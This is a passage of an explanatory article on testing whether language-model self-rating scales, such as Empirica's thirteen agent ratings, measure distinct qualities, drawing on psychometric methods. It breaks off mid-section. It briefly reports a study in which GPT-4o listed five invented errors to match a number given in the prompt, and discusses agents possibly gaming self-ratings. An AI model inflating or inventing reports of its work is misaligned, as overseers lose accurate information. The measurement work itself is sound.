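# Testing whether AI self-assessment scales measure distinct things

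## What these scales ask, and what it means for their dimensions to be distinct

A self-rating is a number that a language model gives when someone asks it to assess itself or its own work. The most common kind is verbalised confidence, the model's stated estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Some newer tools and studies ask for several numbers at once, such as how much the model knows about a task, how uncertain it is, and how much effort it spent. Each of these qualities is a dimension of the scale, and people who read the ratings usually treat them as separate pieces of information. That may be a mistake, because seven numbers could measure seven qualities or could be one overall judgement repeated seven times with some noise, and nobody can tell which from a single set of ratings. Psychologists met the same problem long ago in questionnaires and rating forms for people,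 and many of the tests that researchers now apply to language models come from that work.

### Two scales in use

Empirica is David Van Assche's open-source software for coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code with little supervision. An agent using it rates itself from 0 to 1 on thirteen dimensions before starting a task, after investigating but before changing any code, and at the end. *Measuring What Your AI Learned*, a post by Van Assche from April 2026, gives the example of an agent adding login checks to a web application. The agent first rates "know" at 0.45 and "uncertainty" at 0.40. It changes these ratings to 0.82 and 0.15 after reading the code, and to 0.90 and 0.08 after finishing the job. Van Assche treats the 0.45 rise in "know" from start to finish as the amount the agent learned.

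In version 1.3, the middle round let the agent go ahead only if it rated know at 0.70 or more and uncertainty at 0.35 or less; otherwise the agent had to investigate further. Van Assche claims that this pair of thresholds "reliably predicts successful task execution", and that the thirteen dimensions emerged from more than 600 working sessions with several models. The project page gives no success rates for tasks above and below the thresholds, so for now this is a developer's report about his own tool. Version 1.9.2 of Empirica, from May 2026, keeps the thirteen ratings but makes the uncertainty threshold depend on how critical the work is, and it sets the self-ratings beside automatic checks such as test results. Van Assche's *Grounded Calibration vs Self-Assessment* justifies these checks by describing self-assessment as structurally unreliable and comparing it to a student grading their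 own exam.

The project page and the April post both gloss the thirteen ratings, not always in the same way:

| Rating | Gloss on the project page | Gloss in the April post |
|---|---|---|
| engagement | actively processing or disengaged | how actively the agent is working the problem |
| know | depth of domain knowledge | domain understanding |
| do | execution capability | ability to execute |
| context | access to relevant information | awareness of the surrounding state |
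| clarity | how clear the understanding is | how clear the path forward is |
| coherence | whether the pieces fit together | internal consistency |
| signal | signal-to-noise in available information | information quality versus noise |
| density | information richness | relevant knowledge per unit of context |
| state | current working state | current state of the system or project |
| change | rate of progress or change | amount of change made |
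| completion | task completion level | progress toward the goal |
| impact | significance of the work | significance of the work |
| uncertainty | explicit tracking of doubt | what the agent does not know |

Some of these dimensions are hard to define. It is unclear what quantity a 0.7 for "current working state" measures. "Clarity" refers to understanding in one column and to the next step in the other, and the post nearly defines "uncertainty" as whatever "know" doesn't cover.

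The other scale is a research instrument. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked models for seven ratings from 1 to 10. Six come from cognitive appraisal theory, which describes how people evaluate their situations. Effort, understanding and ability form a competence group, and pleasantness, esteem and goal relevance form an affective group. The seventh rating is confidence. The researchers gave 38 tasks to twelve models, ranging from commercial systems such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The tasks cover eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science, multilingual reasoning and known failure modes. The easier tasks, such as finding checkmate in one move and unscrambling words, came from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. The harder tasks came from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. Each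 domain had about 400 questions on average at each level of difficulty.

Each model answered the question and then rated itself in the same reply. Six of the ratings came in random order, and confidence always came last so that it wouldn't influence the others. The researchers left terms like self-esteem undefined because they wanted the models' default responses, and they took no position on whether the ratings reflect any real self-monitoring. They worded the effort question more carefully. It asks how much effort the model *expended*, because they thought asking how much the task *required* would only measure the task's difficulty. Whether the ratings reflect that difference needs to be tested. The main result was that effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did, which gives a practical reason to ask whether the scales measure distinct things.

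On nearly every dimension of both scales, a high number is the favourable answer. The main exceptions are uncertainty in Empirica and, less obviously, effort in the study, where a 10 means the model found the task a strain. The shared direction is a problem because a model that simply tended to write high numbers would look consistently able, clear-headed and engaged.

### What a second rating is worth

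The Empirica gate is meant to stop an agent from attempting tasks it isn't ready for, and it checks both the agent's know rating and its uncertainty rating. Suppose each rating wrongly passes the check on one in five of those tasks. If the two ratings go wrong independently, the agent gets past both on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the tasks, or one in twenty-five. If both ratings reflect the same judgement, they go wrong on the same tasks and the agent still gets through on one in five, so the second rating adds no protection.

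With these thresholds, the uncertainty check could never stop anything that the know check had let through if an agent always wrote uncertainty as 1 minus know. A know rating of at least 0.70 would then mean an uncertainty of at most 0.30, which is already under the limit of 0.35. The ratings in Van Assche's login example are close to this pattern, with know and uncertainty adding up to 0.85 at the start, 0.97 at the gate and 0.98 at the end. One example is little evidence about real sessions, but sums close to 1 are the pattern to look for in them.

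Van Assche argues that pairing the ratings prevents gaming, because an agent cannot claim both high know and high uncertainty without the tool catching the contradiction. This seems to undercut the case for having both ratings. If high know must always go with low uncertainty, the uncertainty rating can largely be predicted from the know rating. A better defence would be that an agent can honestly rate both high. It might know a web framework thoroughly and still have no idea how this project distinguishes administrators from ordinary users (the login example logs an unknown of this kind). If so, high know with high uncertainty is the most useful combination the scale could produce, and a tool that flags it as an error discards that information.

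Overlap also makes the scores less useful for diagnosing problems. An operator who sees a high "know" score and a low "context" score might give the agent more project files, while one who sees a low "know" score might switch to another model. Those responses make sense only if the two scores measure different things. Several questions about one quality measure it more reliably than a single question, so overlap can be useful as long as everyone knows about it and doesn't count the answers as independent evidence.

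### The terms of measurement

A construct is the quality that a rating is supposed to reflect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A definition for language models has to assume less. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of language models, use the word for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. That definition is enough for what follows. Under it, "uncertainty" can be a construct if the uncertainty ratings behave as uncertainty ratings should.

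It is hard to say how the scales should behave, because no independent measure settles how uncertain a model "really" is. Cronbach and Meehl dealt with the human version of this problem. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, if ambitious students mind failing more. That correlation fits both explanations, but other evidence favours anxiety. The scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Similarly, if an agent's know ratings are higher on tasks where its code passes the tests, the ratings may track knowledge or,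 equally, how easy the task looks.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a rating that repeats when someone repeats the measurement. If an agent's know ratings vary across a hundred tasks, and 60% of that variation comes back when the agent rates the same tasks again, the reliability is 0.6 and the rest is noise. Reliability does not show that the rating measures knowledge, because a bad measure can repeat perfectly well. It does limit how strongly two ratings can correlate. If the noise in one rating is unrelated to the noise in the other,

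observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

So two ratings that reflect exactly the same judgement, each with reliability 0.6, will correlate at only 0.6. An analyst who expected a correlation near 1 might call them distinct, even though they differ only because of noise.

The other terms concern validity, and two of them come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. Campbell and Fiske insisted that the measures be as different as possible, because agreement between two nearly identical questions is closer to reliability. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. A measure can lack it by correlating too highly with something it was meant to differ from.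 One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst, as measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87. The reliabilities of the two measures were 0.83 and 0.92, so by the formula above the highest correlation to expect was also about 0.87, which means the wheel did not distinguish hunger from thirst.

An older test meant to measure social intelligence failed in a similar way. Its subtests on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, but most of their correlations with subtests of ordinary mental alertness were higher. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate dimension.

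Incremental validity is how much a rating improves prediction once other ratings are in use. This is a stricter requirement than predicting well alone. For example, a temperature in Fahrenheit predicts the weather as well as the same temperature in Celsius, but it adds nothing if you already have the Celsius reading.

### Three meanings of "distinct"

Calling two self-ratings distinct can mean three things. The first is that, across many tasks, they correlate less than they would if they measured the same thing, given their reliabilities. The second is that each rating adds to the prediction of some outcome, such as whether the code passes its tests. The third is that each responds to its own cause, so that removing the project files lowers the context rating but leaves the know rating about the same. These claims need different evidence, and one can easily be true when another is false.

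Here is an invented agent with three of Empirica's ratings on four tasks:

| Task | know | uncertainty | impact | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a label, familiar code | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| Fix a payment fault, familiar code | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes |
| Fix a label, unfamiliar code | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no |
| Fix a payment fault, unfamiliar code | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | no |

Know and uncertainty correlate at −1, so they carry the same information. Impact has zero correlation with know, so it is statistically distinct. It also has its own cause, since it changes when the task changes from a label to a payment fault but not when the code changes from familiar to unfamiliar. Impact does not predict success, because at each level of impact one task passes and one fails. Someone building a gate should therefore leave it out, but it might be the most useful score on the list for deciding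 which changes a person ought to review.

A rating can improve prediction without measuring anything new. Suppose one underlying judgement accounts for 25% of the variation in success, and know and uncertainty are both noisy measures of it with reliability 0.6. Know alone then accounts for 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, of the variation. Combining the two ratings averages out some of the noise and raises the reliability to 0.75, so together they account for about 19%. With enough tasks that gain would be statistically significant, even though both ratings measure the same judgement and asking the know question twice would have produced the same gain.

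Ratings that always move together can still have different causes. In ordinary sessions, an agent that opens the right files may raise its know and context ratings together every time, so no analysis of the session logs could separate them. An experimenter who withheld the files might find that one rating changes without the other. Conversely, an effort rating that tracks question length could be distinct from confidence, and could even predict failure if long questions tend to be hard. But if the model does ten times as much reasoning on the same question and the rating does not change, it does not measure effort.

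### Rival explanations

Several habits of response can produce correlations among ratings, or hide them, whatever the ratings are supposed to measure.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which on these scales would raise ratings of opposite qualities together, such as "know" and "uncertainty". Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number on a later one. It is a real possibility here because a language model generates each word or number from the preceding text, including its own earlier ratings. Social desirability is the tendency to describe oneself in ways others approve of. If post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) rewarded a model for sounding capable or modest, this tendency might shift many of its ratings at once. Halo occurs when one overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. The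 psychologist E. L. Thorndike suspected it in 1920 when he saw that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

The design of a scale can limit these effects, though seldom all of them at once. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put confidence last, which keeps it from influencing the other six ratings but lets all six influence it. That influence may be small, since their check on four of the models, which asked for one rating at a time, gave closely similar numbers. Their prompt also asked the model to describe in words what it felt while solving the task. In the printed version this request comes before the numerical ones, so a model's description of its satisfaction, for example, can influence the ratings that follow.

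Correlations within a single set of ratings cannot distinguish real similarity between traits from a halo effect, because both make the ratings correlate. Campbell and Fiske held that a clear demonstration requires measuring several traits by several methods. In the data they used from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, which could have passed for evidence of a generally good character. But the ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The test's unreliability accounts for part of the gap. Even so, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy predicted their ratings of the child's honesty far better than they predicted the child's courtesy score on the word-association test.

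## Collecting the ratings: who counts as a respondent, and how many questions each dimension needs

To correlate two self-ratings, an analyst needs a set of cases in which both vary. With language models, the cases can be different models, different tasks done by one model, or repeated runs of one model on one task. These choices address different questions, and two ratings can correlate under one choice but not another.

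Suppose four models rate their understanding and their ability from 1 to 10 on three tasks. In this invented example, each cell gives the understanding rating and then the ability rating:

| Model | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| B | 6, 10 | 4, 8 | 2, 6 | 4, 8 |
| C | 10, 6 | 8, 4 | 6, 2 | 8, 4 |
| D | 10, 10 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |

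Within each model, the two ratings correlate at 1. Model B's ability rating is always its understanding rating plus four, so someone who uses only model B learns nothing more from the ability rating. Across the model averages, the correlation is 0, so someone choosing between the models would get different rankings from the two ratings. Pooling all twelve pairs gives a correlation of 0.4, which matches neither the correlation within models nor the one across them.

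If a model gives the same number to every question, its ratings don't vary across tasks, so no correlation can be computed within that model. But if one such model always answers 3 and another always answers 4, the ratings for any two questions correlate perfectly across the two models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that five of their 56 models answered a 300-question personality inventory with a single repeated number.

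Which cases to collect depends on how the ratings will be used. Empirica's gate decides whether one agent should go ahead with one task, so the relevant variation in know and uncertainty is across that agent's tasks. Someone comparing products needs variation between models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report both kinds of result, neither of which implies the other: effort predicted failure within individual models, and larger models reported less effort on average for the same tasks.

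Repeated runs mainly reveal noise, but when the model rates work it has just done, each rerun also produces new work. A lower rating may then be correct because the new answer is worse. To isolate noise in the rating, the experimenter has to keep the work fixed and repeat only the rating question.

A design in which every model rates every item several times can separate all of these sources of variation. *Machine individuality* (2026) used this design to analyze 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words by ten models. It split the variation into what the models agree on about each word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular response to particular words, and leftover noise. The particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, and the analysis could distinguish them from noise only because the ratings were repeated. The same design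 would work for self-ratings, with tasks in place of words.

Some researchers doubt that models can serve as respondents. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, point out that a model trained on many people's writing might resemble a population or a single average individual, and that "no instrument can be validated on a single individual". *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that factor analysis, which looks for a few variables behind many correlations, needs a sample from a population of respondents, and that the population of language models is hard to define. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as an individual and left out factor analysis for this reason. Other researchers have created a sample by prompting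 one model with many personas, but Jung and colleagues object that the results could depend on which personas the researchers choose.

These objections are strongest against claims about models in general. They matter less to an operator who wants to know whether two ratings diverge across one agent's tasks, because the operator can sample tasks from that agent's logs. The result then holds only for that agent and that kind of work.

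### Why thirty runs are not thirty respondents

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) compares querying a model repeatedly to running a reading experiment. A participant who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one participant. Treating such observations as if they came from separate people is called pseudoreplication.

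In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models each question 30 times, which gave 750 answers per question. The repeats make each model's average more precise, but however many there are, a scatter plot comparing the models would have only 25 points. Contreras therefore weighted the runs so that each model counted once.

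The mistake matters because the standard error of a correlation, its typical sampling error, is approximately

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1),

where r is the correlation and n is the number of independent respondents. For a true correlation near zero, 750 respondents would give a standard error of 0.04, while 25 give 0.20. An observed correlation of 0.10 looks like a real effect with the first figure and is well within chance with the second. The table also gives the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.80, calculated with Fisher's transformation because correlations cannot exceed 1.

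| Respondents | Standard error near zero | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 41 | 0.16 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 244 | 0.06 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

With 25 models, two ratings that correlate at 0.80 could be fairly different or nearly identical. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

The effective sample size, the number of independent respondents that would give the same precision, is usually smaller than the number of models because models from one developer often share training data and methods. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) tested 206 models with downloadable weights, but these came from only 11 organisations, and the series a model belonged to accounted for roughly 16 to 22% of the variation in scores. They therefore also checked their main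 results using the organisation as the unit of analysis.

Runs can still be the right unit for questions about particular models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses individual runs to test whether nine named models differ from one another. It averages each model's runs and uses the nine models as the cases when comparing groups of providers.

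Tasks are much easier to add than models, so a study of one agent can reach a few hundred cases. Its tasks may not be independent either. Twenty questions about one passage, or twenty fixes to one code repository, share whatever makes that passage or repository hard, so the analysis should group tasks by passage or repository.

### Why one question per dimension is too few

Empirica and Bhattacharyya's study each use one question per dimension. Lin calls single-item measures "psychometrically indefensible" for complex psychological qualities. That may be too harsh for a rating of confidence in a single answer, since an experimenter can check the rating against whether the answer was right. But using only one question per dimension is a serious problem when testing whether the dimensions are distinct.

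Suppose an agent's know and context ratings correlate at 0.55 across several hundred tasks. They could be noisy measures of one judgement, each with a reliability of 0.55, or ratings of two different things, each with a reliability of 0.80 and an underlying correlation of about 0.69. If each dimension has only one question, answered once per task, the analyst can't tell which is true.

Repeating the same question averages out random variation but not quirks of wording. An agent might take "context" to mean the length of the conversation when the designer meant access to the relevant files. If it made that mistake every time, the rating would look very reliable, and only a second wording could expose the problem.

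An accident provided an estimate of how noisy single questions are. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, analysed 45 questionnaires that they had put to 50 models. Two more questionnaires in the raw data overlapped with ones on the list, so the models had answered some questions twice. In the follow-up study, Plisiecki and colleagues found that the two answers to the same question correlated at only about 0.53 across models. (An agent's ratings across tasks would need their own estimate, since reliability depends on the cases.)

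Averaging several questions reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of k questions = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between any two of the questions. With r at 0.53, two questions have a reliability of 0.69, four reach 0.82 and twelve reach 0.93. The formula assumes that the questions are equally good and their errors independent.

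In practice the gain is smaller, because different questions about a quality correlate less with each other than one question does with its own repeat. With an r of 0.53, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.96 for 24 questions, but Plisiecki and colleagues' scales of 24 different questions had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.94. Average correlations between questions, calculated from those reliabilities, are about 0.16 to 0.39. At those values, a scale needs roughly 6 to 21 questions to reach a reliability of 0.80.

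A narrow rating tied to a single task, such as "know", would probably need fewer questions. But even six for each of Empirica's thirteen dimensions would make 78 at every checkpoint, which is a lot for an agent to answer in the middle of a job. A more practical plan is to test the long version offline and keep the best one or two questions per dimension for daily use.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

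Spearman's correction for attenuation turns round the earlier formula for noisy ratings, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If two single-question ratings correlate at 0.45 and each has a reliability of 0.53, their correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.45 / 0.53, or about 0.85, so ratings that looked only moderately related overlap heavily. When only one of the two measures is noisy, the highest correlation they can show is the square root of its reliability, here 0.73. For this reason, Plisiecki and colleagues regarded correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between a single question and a broad dimension as about as high as possible.

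Errors in the reliability estimates carry over into the corrected correlation. If 50 models answer each question twice, a reliability of 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.10. Raising both reliabilities by 0.10 lowers the corrected correlation to 0.71, and lowering both by 0.10 raises it to 1.05, which is impossible for a correlation. A study should therefore report a range for the corrected value.

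Shared errors are harder to deal with. On a given run, a model may rate itself generously on everything. This inflates the correlation between ratings in the same reply, and the correction then inflates it further. One remedy is to hold the task and the finished work fixed and correlate the "know" rating from one run with the "uncertainty" rating from another.

### Second wordings and separate conversations

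Parallel forms are versions of a questionnaire that measure the same constructs with different wording. For the "know" dimension, one form might ask an agent how well it understands the login code. A second could paraphrase that question, and a third could ask how accurately the agent could describe the functions it needs to change without opening a file. Plisiecki and colleagues built the three forms of their Pinocchio Inventory this way, writing the third from definitions of the qualities without using the original sentences.

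A second form that closely paraphrases the first may repeat its quirks, but one that differs too much may measure something else. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase their questions and two researchers adjust the results. Because even a careful paraphrase can change human answers, they then gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. They measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed the same. A model that always answers 4 would be perfectly consistent by this measure, so a study of self-ratings also needs the correlation between forms.

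Asking each question in a fresh conversation stops earlier ratings from influencing later ones. For ratings of finished work, the experimenter can copy the conversation once the work ends and ask one question in each copy. If a tool normally asks for all its ratings in one reply, the study should also collect them that way, with the questions in random order, and compare the two sets of results.

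Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, affects how much its answers vary. At a temperature of 0, a model mostly repeats itself, so reliability looks nearly perfect even though a reworded question might get a different answer. Lin also warns about software that answers a repeated prompt with a stored reply, and about providers that update a model without changing its name. A dataset therefore needs to record the exact model version, date, settings and prompts.

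Refusals need recording because they are rarely random. Plisiecki and colleagues couldn't score 23 of their 206 models, mostly ones that often refused. A model that refuses to describe distress might well have denied it if it had answered, so dropping such models could distort a comparison. When the researchers lowered the minimum number of valid answers per scale from 18 of 24 to 6, their result on model size barely changed.

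Because ratings are easy to collect, researchers can try many prompts and analyses and report only the one that worked. Lin recommends registering a plan in advance, first for developing the questions and then for the main study. The plan should fix the unit of analysis, the main comparisons, the treatment of refusals and a rule for when to stop. One rule is to keep running until the 95% confidence interval around a model's average is no wider than ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5, that takes about 24 runs. Contreras registered a plan and then published every departure from it, so readers can see which analyses came later.

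### What the dataset must contain

- A label for the model version, developer, task and run behind every rating, so that an analyst can compare the right cases.
- Enough independent models or tasks for the precision the question demands.
- At least two wordings per dimension, including some in which agreement means less of the quality.
- Repeat ratings of the same finished work, some from separate conversations.
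- The exact prompt, question order, settings and date, with the full reply as well as the extracted number.
- Every refusal and unusable answer.
- An outside measure of success, such as test results.
- Some tasks in which the experimenter deliberately changed one thing, such as access to the project files.
- The registered plan and a list of departures from it.

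## Checking whether the numbers follow the task or cluster on favourite values

A sensible first check on any set of self-ratings is to count how often each number appears. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model may give the same few numbers whatever the task. Correlations between such ratings can be strong or weak for reasons unrelated to knowledge or uncertainty.

### A few numbers account for most answers

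Dai and Wang (2026) made this count for verbalised confidence in *Beyond 0–100*. They gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

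| Model | Commonest rating | Share of ratings | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values used | Correct when giving the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
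| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Ratings can cluster even when they follow the task, because a model that gets most questions right should often write 95. But every model in the table was right less often than its most common rating implied. A rating of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost no information about whether the answer was right, because the model was right on 79% of the questions it rated 100 and on 78% of all questions.

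Those two percentages also imply that about 65% of Gemini's wrong answers were rated 100. A right answer can at best tie with those, so the AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half) can't be much above 0.6. Dai and Wang report 0.79, so some of these figures must be wrong. The clustering itself is not much in doubt, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which ratings bunched at one end of the scale, but Dai and Wang's figures for how well confidence separates right from wrong answers warrant more caution.

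### How clustering distorts later tests

Suppose an agent rates "know" and "context" from 0 to 100 on nine tasks:

| Task | know | context | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | yes |
| B | 95 | 95 | yes |
| C | 95 | 90 | yes |
| D | 95 | 90 | no |
| E | 90 | 95 | yes |
| F | 90 | 95 | no |
| G | 90 | 90 | yes |
| H | 90 | 90 | yes |
| I | 40 | 40 | no |

Across the first eight tasks, the know and context ratings have a correlation of 0. Adding task I raises it to 0.98. Neither figure is strong evidence about whether the two ratings measure distinct things, because the first depends on differences of five points and the second on a single task. When ratings cluster, analysts should recompute every correlation without the few most extreme cases.

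Ties make it hard to tell whether the know score predicts success. Of the table's 18 comparisons between a task that passed and one that failed, six are ties. Know has an AUROC of 0.67, but without task I it drops to 0.5, which is chance. Using a threshold doesn't help either, because any cutoff from 41 to 90 accepts the same eight tasks.

Clustering also makes a noisy rating look stable. If a model picked its rating at random, regardless of the task, and wrote 95 nine times in ten and 90 otherwise, two ratings of the same task would match 82% of the time, even though the rating's reliability would be zero.

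Clustering also makes it harder to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts ratings into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each. With ten bins of equal width, the know ratings above fall into only two or three, depending on whether 90 is grouped with the eighties or the nineties. The choice of bins can change the result considerably. Dai and Wang report that the same GPT-5.2 ratings on MMLU gave a calibration error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

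### Changing the range

If a rating reflects a judgement about the task, it should change in proportion to the scale. A model that would write 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 should write about 58 on a scale from 0 to 73.

Dai and Wang tested this in two ways. They first kept 100 as the top of the scale and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and then 60, each time telling the model that the lowest number meant no confidence. The ratings did not spread out to fill the shorter scale. On the scale from 60 to 100, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered 3.1% of the range, compared with 7.8% on the full scale.

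The researchers then used ranges with unusual limits. On the ordinary scale, multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of ratings, depending on the model. On a scale from 0 to 73, they still made up 71% to 83%, although only a fifth of the available numbers are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share fell to between 58% and 68%, but 9% to 21% of ratings were clearly outside the permitted range. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU were still multiples of five.

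Rounding an estimated 68% chance of success to 70% does little harm by itself. The numbers' failure to spread out on the shortened scales is more worrying, because it suggests that some models write a number in the nineties regardless of what it is supposed to mean.

### The case for a scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang recommend replacing the usual scale with one from 0 to 20. They scored models on the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which they call metacognitive efficiency, though their formulas do not match the standard definition of that ratio. All six models scored higher with the new scale, as did Llama 3 8B, which they added for this comparison, and the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.82.

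In the standard version, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, such as a faint tone and silence. It is calculated from the person's answers, not their confidence ratings. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that the person used all the information behind their answers when rating their confidence.

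Dai and Wang instead compute meta-d′ as

z(share of right answers rated above a cut-off) − z(share of wrong answers rated above it),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. This is a simpler quantity known as type-2 d′, and it depends on the cut-off. They also compute d′ from the confidence ratings, so their ratio compares the same ratings at two cut-offs. The published numbers are consistent with this. Dividing meta-d′ by the ratio gives LLaMA-4-Maverick a d′ of about 2.0 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, even though its accuracy was 76% on both.

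Scales are hard to compare because the results depend on the cut-off for high confidence. Dai and Wang set it at 90% of the range, with 95% as an alternative. With the 90% cut-off, a rating of 95 counts as high on the scale from 0 to 100 but low on the scale from 60 to 100, where the cut-off is 96. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 counts as high. Part of the fall on shortened scales, and part of the gain on the scale from 0 to 20, could therefore come from where the cut-off falls among the models' favourite numbers.

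AUROC needs no cut-off and would be a fairer comparison, but Dai and Wang give it only for the scale from 0 to 100. Calibration error was also lowest on the scale from 0 to 20, dropping from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2, though that measure depends on the choice of bins. The shorter scale did spread the ratings out more, with multiples of five making up 61% of GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU, down from 94%. It is therefore worth trying, but it may not improve a model's self-assessment.

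### Numbers planted before a question

A favourite number can come from training, but the prompt can also supply a number. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They estimated about 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

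Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran two versions of this experiment on eleven models. In one, the model first said whether a quantity was higher or lower than a planted number, such as whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the quantity. The researchers used 60 questions, each with a high and a low planted number, and normally asked each version 100 times. They measured the pull as

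(median answer after the high number − median answer after the low number) / (high number − low number),

ignoring the sign. A pull of 0 means the planted number had no effect, and a pull of 1 means the answers moved as far as the planted numbers did. People typically score 0.4 to 0.6. In the other version, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican, and the researchers compared the answers with those given without the sentence.

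A question counted as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and large enough, meaning a pull above 0.4 in the first version or an average change above 20% in the second. By that standard, the models were anchored on 22% to 61% of questions. GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of questions in the first version and 13% in the second, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 32% and 15%. The second measure counts any change, including one away from the planted number, so it is better evidence that irrelevant numbers change answers than that they pull answers toward them. These models are also old by now.

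In a more recent experiment, the planted number had a much larger effect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 passages. One prompt gave the number of errors as two below the true count, and another gave it as two above. The counts reported by two GPT and two Claude models were 3.28 to 3.74 higher with the second prompt, or 82% to 94% of the four-error difference. Those reported by two Gemini models were only 0.14 to 0.21 higher. In one case, GPT-4o found a single real error when the prompt gave no number, but listed the same error and five invented ones when told there were six.

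Yang points out that the design can't separate anchoring from following instructions, since a model told that a text has exactly six errors may just be complying. The same ambiguity applies to self-ratings. If a prompt shows an example reply with "know" at 0.85, an agent that writes 0.85 may be anchoring on the example or following what it takes to be the required format, and in either case the number doesn't come from the task.

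### Earlier scores

The planted number can also be an earlier rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another, the researchers also told it that the text was a revision and gave it an attempt number and an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

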